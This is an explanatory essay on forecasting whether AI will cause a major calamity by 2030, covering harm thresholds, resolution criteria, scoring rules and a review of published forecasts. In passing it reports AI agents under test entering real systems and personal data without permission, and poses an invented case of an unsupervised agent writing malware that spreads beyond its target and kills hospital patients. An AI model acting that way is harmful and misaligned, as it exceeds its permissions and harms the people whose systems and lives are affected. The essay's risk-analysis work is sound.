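# Forecasting whether major AI calamities can be averted by 2030, and what would count as evidence

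## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Forecasting AI calamities means estimating the probability that artificial intelligence will cause harm above a stated size by a stated date. The harm may consist of deaths, lost money or damage to institutions such as elections and banks. The forecaster has to state the threshold along with the probability, because an event that kills at least a hundred people is much more likely than one that kills a million. The forecast period here runs from December 2026 to 31 December 2030. Forecasting also involves finding out whether the safety work of companies, researchers and governments is lowering the probability.

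An AI agent is a language model with access to tools such as a browser or a command line, so that it can act as well as answer. By late 2026 the best agents work on a task for hours without help. In September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had crossed the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework. In November it limited a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers; in testing, that model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Agents under test have reached real systems without permission, and iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* lists cases in France, Australia and India. AI now also does part of the work of building AI. Anthropic,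 the developer of the Claude models, said in a 10 November securities filing that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on what it expects from future models, and that a day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

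### Why four years is an awkward horizon

Four years is too far ahead for a forecaster to simply extend today's trends. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, quotes the estimate. If that rate held, four calendar years would bring about 7.6 years of progress at the older pace, or between 6 and 11 years across the confidence interval. The rate could rise, because METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI itself. It could also fall, since Anthropic has postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes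 para frenar la IA de frontera*. The estimate also covers only Anthropic and uses the company's own version of a capability index.

The record of older technology forecasts is not encouraging. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a count by Fye and coworkers in which about 38–39% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years and 14% at eleven years or more. They counted a forecast as successful if its error was within 30% of the forecast horizon, so a four-year forecast could be a little over a year early or late. As Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* argues, a tally like this is hard to interpret without a baseline, because 39% could reflect poor forecasting on easy questions or good forecasting on hard ones.

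Better evidence comes from forecasts of world politics. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which states would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. As forecasts looked further ahead, accuracy fell faster on the topics where specialists had no short-range advantage. The researchers chose these topics because they change slowly, by less than 25% over 25 years. AI changes faster. In ten days of November 2026, all three large US developers released new flagship models, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

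The same four years are short for institutions. A safety law needs a bill, a vote, an agency with staff, and rules that companies have had time to meet. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call the prospects for federal legislation grim, though far from zero, if only a handful of months remain, and they put more hope in the states. In California, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January on a report that recommends state powers to cap AI's self-improvement and to order emergency shutdowns. Even if a law granting those powers passed early in 2027, officials would have less than four years to build the capacity to use them.

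### Three questions that people run together

The forecast involves three questions: whether a major AI calamity will happen by 2030, whether people can prevent one, and, if none happens, whether anyone will be able to tell why. Each question needs its own evidence, and a good answer to one may not settle the others.

A risk can be preventable and still probable. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of disaster from AI is not fixed. He thinks it depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and that the right choices can make it very small. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agrees that choices matter but disputes which ones would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown.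 Because the United States leads China by much less than that, he thinks it probably also requires an international agreement. Amodei runs a company whose strategy assumes that it can build AI safely, so his optimism needs independent support. For a forecast to 2030, the question is how much of the available risk reduction can be achieved in four years, and Lifland's view implies that much of it may not be.

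Prevention is hard to tell from luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a calamity by the end of 2030 is 10% without new safeguards and 5% with them. Out of 100 possible histories with the safeguards, a calamity happens in 5. In 90 others, no calamity would have happened even without the safeguards, and in the remaining 5, the safeguards averted one. The 95 histories without a calamity would look much alike to an observer in 2031. Even though the safeguards halved the risk, they averted a calamity in only 1 in 19 of those histories.

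The observer may also lack the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but outsiders cannot check those conclusions. People with full access can also disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Aryan reported in October, in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*, that none of the organisations in India whose systems AI agents had entered noticed the access.

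Knowing how events turned out does not settle everything either. Tetlock and colleagues rescored their old forecasts as though certain close calls had gone the other way. The specialists' lead over the generalists grew in the scenario where Iran had a nuclear bomb before 2022, but disappeared in the one where a nuclear war occurred before 2022.

### The vocabulary

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that somebody can later check. An invented example is a 3% chance that a single cyberattack carried out by AI agents costs more than $10 billion by the end of 2030. Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether the event has occurred, such as who adds up the cost and whether lost sales count. Under the clairvoyance test that Tetlock and colleagues use, somebody who knew the whole future should be able to answer the question without asking what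 it means. Many old forecasts fail this test. Open Philanthropy quotes one from 1964 that predicted "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 but did not specify how accurate a reliable forecast has to be.

A conditional forecast holds only under a stated assumption. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom Hashim and colleagues quote, gives about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year "on the current development trajectory". That figure doesn't cover what he would expect if governments or companies changed the trajectory. To get an overall probability, a forecaster weights each conditional forecast by the probability of its condition and adds the results. In an invented example, if a safety law has a 25% chance of passing, and the chance of a calamity is 4% with the law and 8% without it, the overall chance is 0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 8% = 7%. The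 law need not be what causes the gap between 4% and 8%, because legislators may pass one only after a bad scare, or only in a calm year when they have time for it.

A base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past, and the reference class is the set of past cases that the forecaster counts. Say that a certain kind of disaster has happened twice in 50 years, both times in the last ten. With the whole period as the reference class the base rate is 4% a year; with the last decade it is 20%. To turn a yearly rate *f* into a risk over *T* years, assuming that the rate stays constant and the years are independent, the forecaster computes

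P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

which gives 15% over four years in the first case and 59% in the second. Both numbers come from the same two disasters. Tetlock and colleagues warn of two shortcuts that people take here. Some add the yearly figures, which overstates the risk (16% and 80% in this example), and some give the yearly figure as the answer for the whole period, which understates it badly.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance occur. For rare events, one can add up the probabilities and compare the sum with the number of events that occurred. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) does this for the probabilities that experts had given for attacks by different groups. The high ends of the experts' ranges implied 5.4 attacks, and apparently one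 took place. If the attacks were independent, accurate probabilities with that sum would produce one attack or none in about 3% of cases at most. The high figures therefore look too high, though one such check is thin evidence about experts in general. A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little, for example by giving a 50% chance of heads on each toss of a fair coin.

A scoring rule measures the accuracy of an individual forecast. The Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both scores as defined here.

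| Stated probability | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log, no event | Log, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

Both rules are proper, meaning forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Somebody who believes *q* and states *p* expects a Brier score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², and the slope of that expression, 2(*p* − *q*), is zero only at *p* = *q*. The choice of rule matters for calamities because, if one happens, the Brier score barely separates a forecaster who said 1% from one who said 0.1%, while the log score separates them clearly. One question that resolves at the end of 2030 is not enough to establish a forecaster's skill under either rule, so a track record has to come from other questions, most of which resolve sooner.

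Superforecasters are generalists with such a record. From 2011 Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers took part in a four-year forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts that they picked out the top 2% of their volunteers, put them into teams and won, even against intelligence analysts. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the best forecasters scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge, were more open-minded and spent more time revising their forecasts. But most of the project's questions ran for only one to six months. For longer horizons, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* cites little beyond a survey on development projects, in which superforecasters gave better ranges than academics for outcomes two to nine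 years away.

Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for revising a forecast when new evidence comes in, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 5% is 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. Then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If a warning sign has a 60% chance of appearing when a calamity is coming and a 20% chance otherwise (invented figures again), seeing it has a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds go from 1:19 to 3:19, and the forecast rises from 5% to about 14%. If the sign doesn't appear, the ratio is 40% over 80%, or one half, and the forecast falls to about 2.6%. A forecaster who would raise the forecast on seeing the sign therefore has to lower it if the sign doesn't appear.

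A forecaster can multiply likelihood ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent, given the outcome. AP (2026) reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and The Indian Express carried the same finding. Both stories rely on the same METR assessment, so together they justify only one revision to the forecast.

### The order of the work

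A forecaster who has these tools can take the job in nine steps.

1. Define the event: the threshold of harm, what makes AI its cause, and what would show that people averted it.
2. Read the forecasts that others have published, with attention to their definitions and deadlines.
3. Make a first estimate from past harm.
4. Trace the paths by which AI could cause a calamity, and assess the safeguards on each.
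5. Choose indicators that will resolve before the deadline, and write down in advance how far each should move the forecast.
6. Weigh the incidents and near misses that have already happened.
7. Forecast what governments and companies will do.
8. Combine the estimates, and revise them as evidence arrives.
9. Judge how much confidence the resulting number deserves.

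## Deciding what counts as a calamity, as AI-caused and as averted

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025) is a draft question from a forecasting site's review queue. It has a ten-year horizon, a one-month window for forecasts and no resolution criteria. Its description is only a link to a news story about warnings from chief executives. The draft doesn't specify whether the millions must die in one event, whether a war fought with AI-guided weapons would count, or who would decide, so two forecasters who expected the same future could give very different answers. The one reader who commented suggested asking instead what share of countries would adopt AI regulations to prevent such events, which would be easier to check but would no longer measure deaths.

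Changing only how much harm counts as a calamity can change the forecast more than tenfold. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on a standing panel called LEAP gave a 62% chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The panel's median for AI killing a tenth of humanity within five years was between 1% and 5% by 2050, depending on how fast AI advances. Estimates differ even more between studies. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about harm up to 2030, and the average probability of a "catastrophic" outcome reached 21.5% for one type of risk. They note that forecasting tournaments had produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, and they point to the difference in definitions, since a catastrophe began at 1 million deaths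 in their study and at about 800 million in the tournaments. Their definition also counts a $100 billion loss with no deaths, which probably matters more than the lower death threshold. The studies also asked different people, so wording can't explain the whole gap.

### How large the harm must be

The forecasting site Metaculus has two versions of one question, with different thresholds. *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* requires 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the other version, which opens with the same words, requires 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. California's law on the most advanced models sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York first set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries and later changed it to more than 50, according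 to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A liability bill drafted by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

| Source | Deaths | Money | Money ÷ deaths | AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
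| AGORA, California law | more than 50, including serious injuries | more than $1 billion | $20 million | expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, unsupervised crime or cyberattack, or escape from control |
| Future of Life Institute, model bill | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million | cause of the harm |
| Metaculus, smaller event | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million | malfunction |
| Metaculus, larger event | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million | malfunction |
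| Forecasting Research Institute, harm event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion | "AI-driven" event |
| Saeri and colleagues | more than 1 million | more than $100 billion | $100,000 | any of 24 types of risk |
| Forecasting Research Institute, global catastrophe | 10% of humanity within five years | none | – | direct cause |
| Extinction questions | everyone, or in some versions all but a few thousand | none | – | varies |

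The fourth column is the money threshold divided by the death threshold, and it varies by a factor of 20,000. Under the LEAP wording, an accident that kills 60 people qualifies, but a cyberattack that costs $90 billion and kills nobody does not. Saeri and colleagues' wording is biased toward financial harm, since a $100 billion loss is much easier to imagine than a million deaths. They also count "civilizational-scale" damage to things like democracy and privacy, and they acknowledge that their levels may not match across types of harm. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths.

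The study's full severity scale, which MIT FutureTech publishes, has a gap between "severe" financial loss, which ends at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" loss, which starts at $100 billion. A cyberattack that causes $40 billion in losses therefore fits no level. Slides about the study on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, include the assumption that ambiguous cases round down.

Adding deaths and money together is one way to avoid lopsided thresholds. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, does this in *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, which counts each death as $10 million. An accident with 50 deaths and $500 million in damage would then reach the $1 billion threshold, although it would meet neither the death threshold nor the damage threshold of the smaller Metaculus question.

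### One event or many

California's law and the $1 billion question on Manifold both require a single incident. The Future of Life Institute's bill also lets harm accumulate over a period. The choice matters most for technologies that kill a few people at a time. Road crashes kill roughly 40,000 people a year in the United States. If self-driving cars replaced every human driver there and were ten times as safe, they would still kill about 4,000 people a year. A question that counted those deaths together would resolve as a calamity even though AI had saved about 36,000 lives that year. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* has this problem. Its criteria require one incident or a clearly linked chain, but the question's creator later ruled that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars count together, even if the cars are safer than human drivers.

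The same difficulty arises with financial losses from fraud. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. If AI was essential to one-twentieth of that, the accumulated harm passed $1 billion that year without anything most people would call a calamity.

A short time window solves part of the problem. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, describes 30 forecasts he asked readers to make, including one about a catastrophe caused by AI. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* reproduces that question's wording, which counts only harm within a three-day period. The imaginary fleet of safe cars would kill about 33 people in three days, well below the threshold. But the window would also exclude a badly designed drug that killed 2,000 patients over a year. Manifold's *Before what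 year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* instead adds up separate incidents over 365 days. A better rule would require a common cause, such as one pathogen, one piece of malware or one faulty version of a model, and allow a year for the harm to build up.

### How much AI must contribute

The two Metaculus questions count a calamity only if an AI system behaved unexpectedly. They exclude harm that a person ordered and harm from human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system. An attack by a terrorist who used a chatbot to build a biological weapon would therefore not count, however many people died. LEAP's forecasters, who answered a broader question, most often expected the harm to come from AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. A forecaster asking whether society will reach 2030 without a calamity should include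 both malfunction and misuse, and record which one occurred.

Definitions differ in how much AI must contribute to the harm, from a small part to the dominant one. California's law applies when a model would "materially contribute" to the harm. The 1,000-death question on Manifold requires AI to be "a primary cause", while Carlini's requires it to be the primary cause, judged by who is legally or morally at fault. The $1 billion question on Manifold counts a disaster if a person tells an AI to cause it and leaves the planning to the AI, but not if the AI only helps with research. That rule excludes expert-level help with a biological weapon, which is the first danger on California's list.

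If the test is too loose, the event may already have happened. The slides on NIST's site quote an expert who thought AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. This is one person's guess, and casualties include the wounded. But if it is even roughly right, a question that counts any material contribution to 1,000 casualties is already settled.

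Asking whether an event would have happened without AI works less well as a test of causation as AI spreads. Some of LEAP's forecasters argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. If every hospital, bank and army uses AI in 2029, almost any disaster would have gone differently without it. The criteria therefore need to name something specific that the AI did or failed to do, and the test should be what would have happened without that act or failure.

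### Share prices, judges and deadlines

In January 2025, US technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value after the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted attention with a cheap and capable model. If falling share prices counted as damage, that loss would have met every money threshold in the table, even though nothing had broken. The $1 billion question on Manifold excludes share-price falls from bad publicity and brief market crashes that soon reverse, but Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* includes "economic harm from market disruptions". California's law is unclear on this point, because it defines property as tangible or intangible. It is safest to count only direct losses: stolen money, repairs, medical costs and the output of organisations that had to stop work.

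Someone also has to judge the evidence. The 1,000-death question on Manifold can be resolved using an official report or a credible article from a major news organisation, and its creator and the site's moderators decide borderline cases. Outsiders could rarely use California's incident reports to settle a question about one event. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the law exempts those reports from public records requests, and the office's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, contain only anonymised totals.

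Precise rules can produce answers that seem wrong. LEAP included a question on when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, so a forecaster who correctly predicted a dramatic government intervention that summer would still have got the question wrong.

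"By 2030" can mean the start or the end of that year. The forecasts that Saeri and colleagues collected run from late 2025 to late 2030. The Metaculus questions, which say "before 2032", run to the end of 2031. If the risk were 5% a year from January 2027, an invented figure, the cumulative risk would be 14% by the end of 2029, 19% by the end of 2030 and 23% by the end of 2031. This difference is modest compared with the others, and it is the easiest to remove, by writing out the full date.

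### What "averted" means

A calamity is averted if it would have happened without the measures people took but did not happen with them. We can observe only the outcome with those measures, so evidence about what would have happened without them has to be indirect.

Suppose no AI-assisted attack on a power grid succeeds before 2031. Perhaps nobody tried, or the models weren't capable enough. To support the second explanation, evaluators would need to have tested the models with their safeguards switched off and found that they couldn't carry out such an attack. Perhaps the model's developer noticed an attack under way and closed the account. The record would then need to include the attempt, the action that stopped it, and a test of what would have happened otherwise, such as rerunning the attack on an isolated copy of the grid's software. Or the attack may have failed by luck, because the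 attackers' code had a mistake in it. The record would then show an attempt and no safeguard that affected it, and the next attackers might not make the same mistake.

Whether a calamity counts as averted also depends on the threshold and the deadline. A safeguard that reduces the toll of an accident from 2,000 deaths to 900 averts a calamity if the threshold is 1,000 deaths, but not if it is 100. A safeguard that delays a disaster from 2029 to 2032 counts as averting it in a forecast to 2030, even though it only postpones the deaths.

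Successful preparation removes the evidence that it was needed. People call this the preparedness paradox, and the standard example is the year 2000 (Y2K) computer problem. Many programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Scientific American put the cost of repairs at more than $100 billion in the United States and $250 billion worldwide. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Officials said they had averted the problem, while sceptics said there had never been much of one.

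The economist John Quiggin makes the sceptical case in *The Y2K scare* (2005) by comparing places that prepared with places that did not. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, less than a year before the date, yet Italy had hardly any trouble. The many small firms and schools that had done nothing also had hardly any. Quiggin also argues that the evidence was available in advance. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and the consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. No critical system was reported to have failed in 1999, so by that ratio none should have been expected to fail in 2000. Quiggin, in *Y2K*, recalls that a minority drew this conclusion at the time and predicted a non-event even for unprepared countries, which carries more weight than an explanation invented afterwards.

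Defenders of the repair work reply that the unprepared places still had some protection. The Conversation points out that software companies distributed patches around the world, and code reviews had found real faults. Star Tribune's *20 years ago today, Y2K came and went harmlessly* adds that many other countries relied less on computers. Quiggin finds this absurd for a country like Italy. On patches, he argues that if countries could rely on other people's work, the usual claim that somebody had to check huge numbers of individual devices must be wrong.

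Quiggin's comparison is good evidence that small firms and ordinary devices did not need such an expensive effort, but much weaker evidence that the most important systems didn't. Italy repaired its critical systems, though less thoroughly than its critics wanted, so its experience doesn't show what would have happened without repairs. The 1999 figures have a similar limit, because large organisations had already done much of their repair work by then. Code reviews prove that faults existed, but not that the faults would have added up to a disaster. Governments could have narrowed the dispute by running unrepaired copies of important systems with the clock set forward and publishing the results. Instead, as Quiggin complains, Australia accounted for an estimated A$12 billion of public and private spending with a 17-page report that did not try to compare costs and benefits.

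He also notes that the people who recommended full repairs took little personal risk, since they could credit the repairs if nothing happened. AI developers and safety agencies will be in the same position in 2031. A forecaster should therefore write down in advance what would count as evidence that those developers or agencies averted a calamity.

### One invented event under each threshold

Suppose that in March 2029 a criminal gang tells an AI agent to extort money from a hospital chain, gives it no detailed plan and lets it run unsupervised for a weekend. The agent writes malware that spreads far beyond the target and shuts down hospital and payment systems in three countries. Delayed treatment kills 80 people over ten days. Repairs and lost business cost $12 billion. Share prices fall by $150 billion and recover within a month.

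| Threshold | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AGORA, California law | Probably | An unsupervised cyberattack killed more than 50 people; the model must also have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| Future of Life Institute, model bill | Probably | Fewer than 100 people died, but the attack disrupted critical infrastructure |
| Metaculus, smaller event | Disputable | The cost is high enough, but a person ordered the attack and the AI went beyond the order |
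| Metaculus, larger event | No | Both the deaths and the cost are too low |
| Forecasting Research Institute, harm event | Yes | At least 50 people died |
| Saeri and colleagues | No, unless share prices count | Direct losses of $12 billion round down to "severe"; $162 billion would be "catastrophic" |
| Manifold, $1 billion | Yes | The total is $12.8 billion, and the AI led the attack |
| Manifold, 1,000 deaths | No | Too few people died |
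| 10% of humanity, or extinction | No | Too few people died |

If 45 people had died instead of 80, the Forecasting Research Institute's answer would be no, even if the attack had cost just as much money.

### A model question

The following question is an illustration, and the numbers in it are a matter of choice.

*Will AI cause a single event with at least $10 billion of harm, counting each death as $10 million, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030?*

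1. Harm consists of deaths and direct losses, in 2026 US dollars. A thousand deaths are enough without any financial loss. Falls in the price of shares or other assets do not count, and neither do fines or damage to reputation.
2. Harm belongs to a single event if it has one common cause and occurs within 12 months. The total must reach the threshold by 31 December 2030, even if investigators establish this later. Ordinary accidents across a fleet of vehicles do not share a common cause, but accidents from one faulty software update do.
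3. AI means a machine-learning system that produces text, code, designs or decisions, or that controls equipment without step-by-step instructions. An ordinary software bug does not count.
4. A specific output, action or failure of the AI must have been a step in the event. Without that step, the harm would probably have stayed below the threshold. Malfunction, misuse and negligence all count.
5. Harm that armed forces intended in a war does not count. Unintended strikes count, and so do attacks by criminals and terrorists.
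6. Three judges, named when the question opens, decide by majority whether each condition is more likely than not to be true. They may use official investigations, court findings, published research and news reports with named evidence. If credible estimates of the harm differ, the judges take the median. They rule by 31 December 2032, and the answer is no if the evidence is insufficient.

Criterion 5 excludes some terrible possibilities, such as a deliberate massacre with autonomous weapons, so forecasters who care about those should ask about them separately. Damage to institutions also needs its own question, tied to an observable event such as a court annulling a national election because of AI-generated fraud. The invented hospital attack would count, with a total of $12.8 billion.

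If the answer is no, the judges then decide whether people averted such an event. They answer yes only if a public record identifies an attempt or a fault, the measure that stopped it, and a test or comparison showing that harm above the threshold would probably have followed without that measure. They answer no if the evidence shows that no threat came close to causing such an event, or that only luck stopped one. Otherwise they answer "unknown", which will probably be common.

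The same criteria work for calamities of other sizes. Asking the question at $1 billion, $10 billion and $1 trillion, with everything else unchanged, shows how much a forecast depends on the threshold. The RAND draft can be repaired by changing the harm threshold to two million deaths (the smallest number that "millions" can mean), the deadline to 10 June 2035, and the judges' ruling to two years after that.

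## Reading the forecasts already published

Published forecasts of an AI calamity by about 2030 range from 0.01% to 80%. Most of that range comes from differences in how large a calamity must be to count. The rest comes from who answered, what they assumed about AI progress and safeguards, and how the organisers combined the answers. A few of the forecasts contradict each other even after accounting for their different definitions.

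### Dozens of deaths or billions in losses

The most recent estimates come from LEAP, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make monthly forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked all three groups about an "AI-driven" event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The institute reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the public.

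The institute also asked when the event would happen, assuming it happened at all. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying that 25% by the overall chances of 62% and 70% gives a chance of very roughly 15% to 18% by 2031.

This is approximate because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. For example, three invented forecasters might give 30%, 62% and 90% for the event by 2050, and 10%, 50% and 25% respectively for the chance that it comes by 2031 if it comes at all. The medians are 62% and 25%, and their product is 15.5%. But the forecasters' own forecasts for 2031 are 3%, 31% and 22.5%, with a median of 22.5%. If their second answers were 25%, 10% and 50% instead, the product of the medians would still be 15.5%, but their forecasts would be 7.5%, 6.2% and 45%, with a median of 7.5%.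 The institute could find the actual median by multiplying each person's two answers first.

If "by 2031" means the end of 2031 and the risk builds up evenly from the date of the survey, the figures for the end of 2030 are about 13% and 14%.

The forecasting sites give much higher numbers. The median Metaculus forecast for the smaller event, in which an AI malfunction causes 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, was 75% around January 2025. The median for the larger event, with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, was 25% in December 2024. By October 2025 the two forecasts had risen to 80% and 40%. Those later values appear in the list of related questions beneath an older Metaculus question, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, by the users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023). That question was about an AI cyberattack before 2025. Forecasters gave the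 attack a 1% chance, and it did not happen.

On 30 October 2025, traders on Manifold gave a 25% chance of a $1 billion AI incident by the end of 2026 and a 71% chance by the end of 2030. If 2026 ends without such an incident, these forecasts imply that the chance of one by the end of 2030 falls to about 61%. This is the 46% chance of a first incident from 2027 through 2030, divided by the 75% chance of none by the end of 2026.

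The forecasts for the smaller events could be so high because their $1 billion threshold is a hundredth of LEAP's. That does not explain the 40% for the larger Metaculus event. Anything that kills 1,000 people or costs $200 billion also passes LEAP's threshold, so the Metaculus event cannot be more likely than LEAP's over the same period. Metaculus also excludes misuse, which should lower its forecast further. Yet 40% is more than twice what LEAP's answers imply, and Metaculus's period is at most a year longer, which cannot plausibly account for the difference. Unless LEAP's forecasters read "AI-driven" very strictly, the two groups disagree about how likely such events are.

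LEAP deserves more weight in that disagreement because its organisers chose a large panel, and its experts and superforecasters gave similar answers. Only 36 people had answered the larger Metaculus question by December 2024. Some markets have even fewer participants. In February 2026 a Manifold market showed a 73% chance that AI would be blamed for at least 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035, apparently based on bets from six people.

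### The death of a tenth of humanity

LEAP's forecasters also considered a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The institute asked for these probabilities under two assumptions about AI in 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

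| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid ÷ slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

In its headline, the institute says that rapid progress multiplies the risk by about five. For forecasts to 2030 the multiplier is 12.5, although the probabilities are so small that rounding may affect it. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt governments to act before so many people died.

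Weighting the two columns by the chance of each scenario gives an overall probability. If, for illustration, rapid progress has a 25% chance and the slow figure covers everything else, the overall risk by 2030 is 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.08% = 0.31%. At a 10% chance of rapid progress it would be 0.17%, and at 50% it would be 0.54%. This calculation leaves out LEAP's "moderate" scenario.

LEAP's own scenario question is a poor source for those weights. It asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of what had happened. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% for rapid even though they see no chance of rapid progress. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after readers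 pointed out the problem.

Another criticism is that the scenarios start too high. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a critic objects that even the slow scenario describes something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. If progress turned out slower than that, neither column of the table would apply. The objection has weakened since the critic raised it in November 2025, because AI agents learned over the following year to work for hours unaided. Giving the rapid scenario too much weight now looks like the more likely mistake. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expects AGI around 2050 if it arrives this century. Few of the panel's experts can therefore think that the rapid scenario will probably come true by 2030.

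An older set of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* describes the tournament, in which superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks forecast those dangers and dozens of related questions. Saeri and colleagues cite an estimate from the XPT of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century. They also quote estimates from forecasting tournaments of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 for a death toll close to LEAP's figure of a tenth of humanity.

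LEAP's slow-scenario figure of 0.08% and the illustrative 0.31% both fall inside that range, while the rapid-scenario figure is about three times the top of it. These numbers do not show that forecasters have become much more worried since 2022 about a catastrophe of this size by 2030. Different people made the older forecasts, which did not depend on a scenario for AI progress.

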